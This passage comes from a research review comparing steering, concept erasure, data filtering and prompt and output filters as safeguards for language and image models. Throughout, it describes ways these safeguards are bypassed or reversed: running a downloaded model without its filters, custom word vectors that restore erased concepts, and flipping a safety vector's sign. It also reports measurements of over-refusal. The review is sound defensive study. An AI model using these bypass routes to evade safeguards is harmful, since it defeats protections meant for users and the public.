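For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the software put it before the user's request. Prompting steered best, by a wider margin on the larger model. The difference between averages was among the best detectors but steered poorly, and the linear classifier's direction steered even worse. Using the examples to choose sparse autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In text, as in images, a direction that detects a concept well may still control it poorly.

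The low scores for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect bad labels. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the features, which Wu and colleagues say often focus on single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. For several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

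Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, but a developer who wants to suppress a particular harm has to work with that concept whether or not it has a good feature. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Newer methods and their side effects

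*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison that broadly confirms the result. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measured eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, exam performance, social bias and resistance to attack prompts, and averaged them into one figure. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects.

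Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score. One, A-PSR, learns a direction and a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token. On the larger model, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but it worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 0.12 after they were rescaled to a common range. For most methods, side effects grew with steering strength. Methods that learned their interventions through training generally balanced the concept grade against side effects better than those that only averaged activations.

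The side effects were worse when the prompt was not in English. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the difference between averages added about 0.31 points of the concept both in English and in the other languages. But the drop in how well answers addressed the instruction grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the others. For prompting, the drop grew only from 0.11 to 0.20. A developer who tunes a steering vector on English text could therefore underestimate the damage in other languages.

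These benchmarks favour prompting because they test whether a method can add a topic, such as baseball, to an answer when the user does nothing to resist. Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, so a prompt can do this easily. A safeguard has to work when the user is asking for the opposite, and attackers write prompts specifically to override a developer's instructions.

### Turning up refusal

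O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested steering against such users. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already received extensive safety training. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They increased the activation of candidate features one at a time on 250 test questions and kept the one that increased refusals of harmful requests most consistently.

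During generation, they held this feature at a fixed high value for every prompt. The table compares two feature values against a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. The attacks are conversations that lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

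| Safeguard | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher value, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell to 36 percent, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The system prompt stopped slightly more of the long attacks and barely affected either exam score. Of the measures in the table, steering did better than the system prompt only on single harmful requests. Holding the feature at 10 led the model to refuse about 21 points more of those than the system prompt did, but also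 about 22 points more of the harmless requests.

The steered model scored lower on the exams because it gave more wrong answers; the team found no refused questions. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. Raising a feature for Western philosophy sometimes lowered the scores even more than raising the refusal feature did, so the damage was not specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

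The same trade-off appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A mild setting raised refusals of harmful requests from 60 to 80 percent but lowered the GSM8K score from 79 to 61 percent. O'Brien and colleagues do not know why one feature affects so many unrelated abilities. In image generators, forcing features to extreme values pushed activations outside their normal range and caused visible defects. Something similar may happen in language models, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure it.

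Other researchers have shown that steering can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

### Harm that depends on context

Another set of test prompts, XSTest, contains harmless questions that share words with harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6 percent of these harmless questions without steering, 45.6 percent with the higher steering value, and 55.2 percent with the system prompt. Steering raised its refusals of XSTest's harmful questions only from 90.5 to 94.0 percent.

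A detector can check for nudity by looking for exposed bodies in the finished image, whatever the user asked for. Violence in images depends more on context, and harm in text depends on it even more. The word "kill" may refer to a person or a program, and an explanation of a security flaw may help someone repair a website or steal from it. One disguised request in Wild Guard asks how to exploit a flaw in an online shop, supposedly as an educational exercise.

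A single direction therefore covers less of the harm in text than a nudity direction covers in images. The refusal feature makes the model more likely to refuse but does not represent harm, so holding it at a fixed value raises the chance of refusal for every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest having a separate classifier judge the request first, and steering only when the classifier is unsure.

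## How does latent control compare with other safeguards?

In language models, a written instruction often controlled the output better than steering did. Developers of image generators also have simpler options that don't require finding a direction or a feature inside the generator. They can remove harmful pictures from the training data, refuse harmful prompts, or check each picture before the user sees it.

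### Filtering the training data

Stable Diffusion provides a rough test of data filtering, because its developers removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compares version 1.4 with version 2.1, an update of 2.0. The table shows the share of images from the I2P prompts that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, as well as the effect of UCE, which edits the weights, and of a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers during generation.

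| Model | Sexual | Violence | Hate | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 64.8% | 44.9% | 38.6% | 48.9% |
| Version 2.1 (filtered data) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 42.7% | 36.9% |
| Version 1.4 with UCE | 25.5% | 34.1% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.8% | 18.8% | 15.9% | 13.5% |
| Version 2.1 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.6% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 12.4% |

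The version trained on filtered data had a 59 percent lower rate on sexual prompts, but about the same rates on violence and hate, which the filter did not target. With steering, the two versions differed little. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ in other ways and some figures come from earlier papers.

UCE brought version 1.4 to about the same rate on sexual prompts as filtering the training data did. A UCE edit takes less than a minute to calculate, while filtering required training a new model. But those rates are for ordinary prompts, and custom word vectors can bring back most of what UCE erases. A model trained on filtered data has had less chance to learn the concept, so an attacker should be able to recover less of it, though Vice and colleagues did not test this.

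Filtering also cannot remove unwanted combinations of things that are harmless separately. A model that has learned to draw a certain politician and a prison cell may be able to draw the politician in prison, even if no training photograph shows this. If the developer notices a problem only after training, fixing it by filtering requires training the model again. Anyone who has downloaded the model can train it further on the missing kind of picture, although they cannot undo the filtering by deleting code.

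### Refusing harmful prompts

A prompt filter saves compute because it can refuse a request before the generator runs. But filters that look for bad words perform poorly on the I2P prompts, because many of them seem harmless.

Vice and colleagues tested two kinds of filter that classify prompts by meaning. One converts the prompt into a vector and finds the nearest of several points, each labelled with a harmful or safe category. The other uses a language model, Qwen-2.5, to choose the category. The filters flagged between 98.7 and 99.7 percent of the I2P prompts.

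Those figures don't measure how many harmless prompts the filters would refuse, and a filter that refused everything would score 100 percent. Even on I2P, a filter that refused nearly every prompt would block many harmless pictures, because most of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts in the benchmark's original test were acceptable.

The filters were much worse at identifying the kind of harm. On I2P, the nearest-point filter chose the right category 42 percent of the time, and the two sizes of Qwen about 55 percent. Choosing the wrong category doesn't matter if the system refuses the request, but steering away from the wrong category can leave the picture unsafe. When Xiang and colleagues steered sexual prompts away from hate, for example, the share of harmful images went up.

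### Checking the finished picture

An output filter examines the generated picture, so it can catch harmful content however the user worded the request. The system normally has to finish the picture first, although InGuard showed that a check halfway through generation can be nearly as accurate.

False alarms are a larger problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that volume, a filter that blocked one in 1,000 harmless images would block about 4 million of them a week.

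A better classifier can greatly reduce the number of false flags. In November 2026, OpenAI released one that detects child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. The company estimates that, among pictures users upload, it would flag 48 percent fewer than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, raising the share of correct flags from 30 to 58 percent.

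Some flags still need a human check. Reviewers at fal, a platform for running image generators, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

Developers rarely publish such figures. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images. This makes it hard to compare companies' filters with steering and erasure, which researchers usually test on public benchmarks.

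### What OpenAI reports using

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards for the version before Images 2.6. When preparing data, the company uses classifiers to reduce harmful material. When a user sends a request, a language model checks it against the company's policies before the image generator receives it. A second model, which can interpret text and images, then checks the prompt and any uploaded image, and also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

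The system card mentions neither steering nor concept erasure. OpenAI may still use them without saying so, and other companies may take a different approach. For example, InGuard, built by a team at Alibaba, edits the word vectors of risky prompts.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. The table gives some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in this version.

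| Category | Safe image | Request or image blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The filters blocked most of the sexual prompts, while most prompts for violence or hate produced safe images. OpenAI does not explain why those images were safe. The model may have learned to avoid such content, or the prompts may have been too weak to trigger it. The results therefore show how well the whole system works but not how much each safeguard contributes.

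Some of the percentages also rest on very few images. Those for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which Sunburst showed one unsafe image and the previous version, Images 2.0, showed four. For extremism, Sunburst showed no unsafe images, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Across all categories, the rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64 percent, and OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement in the share of unsafe images shown.

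These rates look far better than those for steering, but the two aren't directly comparable. *SHIFT* left about 15 percent of the images from FLUX.1[dev] flagged, in a test that used different prompts, generators and judges from OpenAI's. OpenAI's system can also refuse a request, while a steered generator always produces a picture. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, so its results don't show how the system would do against someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

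Some methods of latent control might not suit OpenAI's generators. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, unlike its earlier DALL·E models, which used diffusion. Guidance that corrects each denoising step would not work in such a model, because it has no denoising steps. Steering activations could still work, since Chrabąszcz and colleagues did this with Infinity, another autoregressive generator.

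### Hosted services and downloaded models

On a hosted service, the steering code runs on the company's computers, where the user cannot change it, so it is as hard to remove as a prompt filter or an output filter. The company can also limit repeated attempts, which both steering and detection are vulnerable to. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will now pause a person's access for 24 hours if they use ChatGPT to look for child abuse material. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban.

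In this setting, the main advantage of steering is that the user can receive a safe picture instead of a refusal. Developers can also add a new concept fairly quickly. In tests of *SHIFT*, building a vector and its classifiers took about 8 minutes for an object and 16 minutes for nudity, while EraseAnything, which retrains FLUX to erase a concept, took 48 minutes. The files for each concept take up about 243 megabytes, most of it for the classifiers.

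When people can download a model, they choose which code to run, and anyone with enough access can get around guidance. Lu and colleagues give this as the reason researchers began to edit weights, and they cite a 2022 tutorial titled "How to remove the safety filter in 5 seconds". *SHIFT* acknowledges this limit. It recommends its method for hosted models and describes it as a complement to editing the weights, since the concept stays in the model.

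| Safeguard | How someone with a downloaded model can undo it |
|---|---|
| Prompt filter or output filter | Run the model without it |
| Guidance or a steering vector | Run the model without it |
| Filtered training data | Train the model further on the missing content |
| Edited weights | Search for inputs that still work, or train the model further |

The last two require more skill and computing power than deleting a few lines of code, so they may be enough to stop a casual user. They do much less against a determined one, as the tests with custom word vectors showed. Editing the weights also helps only if the original model is not already public, because otherwise people can keep using the old file.

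A company that hosts its own model can use steering as one of several layers of protection. If it releases the weights, it cannot rely on steering and has to depend on data filtering and weight edits, whose effects are stored in the weights.

### Can someone reverse a safety direction?

A direction that removes a concept can also add it. *SHIFT* uses the same formula for both:

X′ = X ± αv

The same vector suppresses the concept with a minus sign and adds it with a plus sign. The team used this to add smiles to faces and to turn women into men. They did not report using the nudity vector to add nudity, but the formula allows it.

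A vector computed on one model can also work on another. The team computed a nudity vector on FLUX.1[schnell], the fast version of FLUX, and used it on FLUX.1[dev], the slower one. The number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for a vector computed on FLUX.1[dev] itself. If the transfer also works with the vector's sign reversed, publishing a safety vector for one model could help someone misuse a closely related one.

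However, only someone who controls the model's activations can change the sign. Users of a hosted service cannot. Someone who has downloaded the model can, but they can also run it without any safeguard or train it on harmful pictures.

Keeping the vector secret would not hinder attackers much. Anyone with the model and a suitable graphics card could make a similar one in minutes from short text prompts, without any harmful pictures.

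The objection is stronger for a model whose developer has edited the weights to avoid a concept. If the model can still draw the concept, adding the right direction might bring it back, as custom word vectors do. An attacker might then be able to use a vector computed on the unedited version. Whether this works probably depends on how much the edit changed the activations the vector acts on.

### Who decides what to suppress?

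Lu and colleagues warn that people could misuse concept erasure to suppress "culturally or politically significant concepts". The mathematics is the same for harmful content and for content that someone in power dislikes. A developer who can use UCE to erase "nudity" can just as easily use it to erase a protest movement or a banned flag by entering its name.

A government can also censor through ordinary filters, for example by demanding that a company block a list of words to prevent pictures of a protest. But a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the service has blocked something. With steering or erasure, a person who asks for a protest might receive a picture of a quiet street, with no sign of interference. A hosted service could reduce this problem by telling users when steering has changed a picture. In *SHIFT*, for instance, the gate already computes how strongly to steer each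 prompt, and that number could trigger a notice. Edited weights provide no such signal, so users would have to rely on the developer to publish a list of what it erased.

Vice and colleagues study the trade-off between safety and censorship using a method whose strength the developer can set. When a filter flags a prompt, the software runs two generations from the same starting noise, one following the user's prompt and the other a safe text for that category of harm. For part of the process, it mixes the two in chosen proportions. If a number in the compressed image is 0.2 in the user's version and 0.6 in the safe one, giving the safe version a weight of 0.95 produces 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.58.

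The method made Stable Diffusion 1.4 much safer only when the safe text almost completely replaced the user's. The share of flagged images on I2P fell from 48.9 percent to 35.5 percent with a weight of 0.75 on the safe text, to 31.9 percent with 0.85, and to 12.8 percent with 0.95.

The content of the safe text therefore matters a lot. Vice and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write these texts, and it produced "full clothing" for sexual content and "a beautiful natural scene" for shocking content. The second text could turn a requested picture of a famine or a battlefield into something closer to a landscape. A test for harmful images would count that as a success, but a journalist or a history teacher might call it censorship.

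Vice and colleagues suggest that adjustable settings could suit different cultures, but in their design the company that provides the model defines the categories and the safe texts. Adjustable settings make it easier to loosen a restriction that is too strict, but a company or government can tighten restrictions just as easily.

A safeguard can also suppress harmless content by accident. Vice and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for harmless phrases worded similarly to each kind of harm, such as "gut-wrenching laughter" and "shooting for the stars". They measured how far each safeguard moved the output for these phrases towards the output for an empty prompt, where 0 means no movement. UCE moved the harmful concepts by 18.3 on average and the harmless phrases by 13.5. Receler, another erasure method, moved the harmless phrases slightly further than the harmful concepts (13.8 compared with 12.8).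 When a model whose text encoder had been retrained to avoid violence was given the prompt "a chef slicing a piece of meat", it left out both the knife and the meat.

These phrases are a severe test because the team chose them for their closeness to harmful ideas. Vice and colleagues score every method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, including their own, as having no such side effects, because such methods do not change harmless prompts. That holds for their method only if the prompt filter makes no mistakes. Their tests of image safety used the benchmark's labels instead of the filter's decisions. In a real service, the filter would sometimes flag a harmless prompt, and the user would get a picture based mostly on the safe text.
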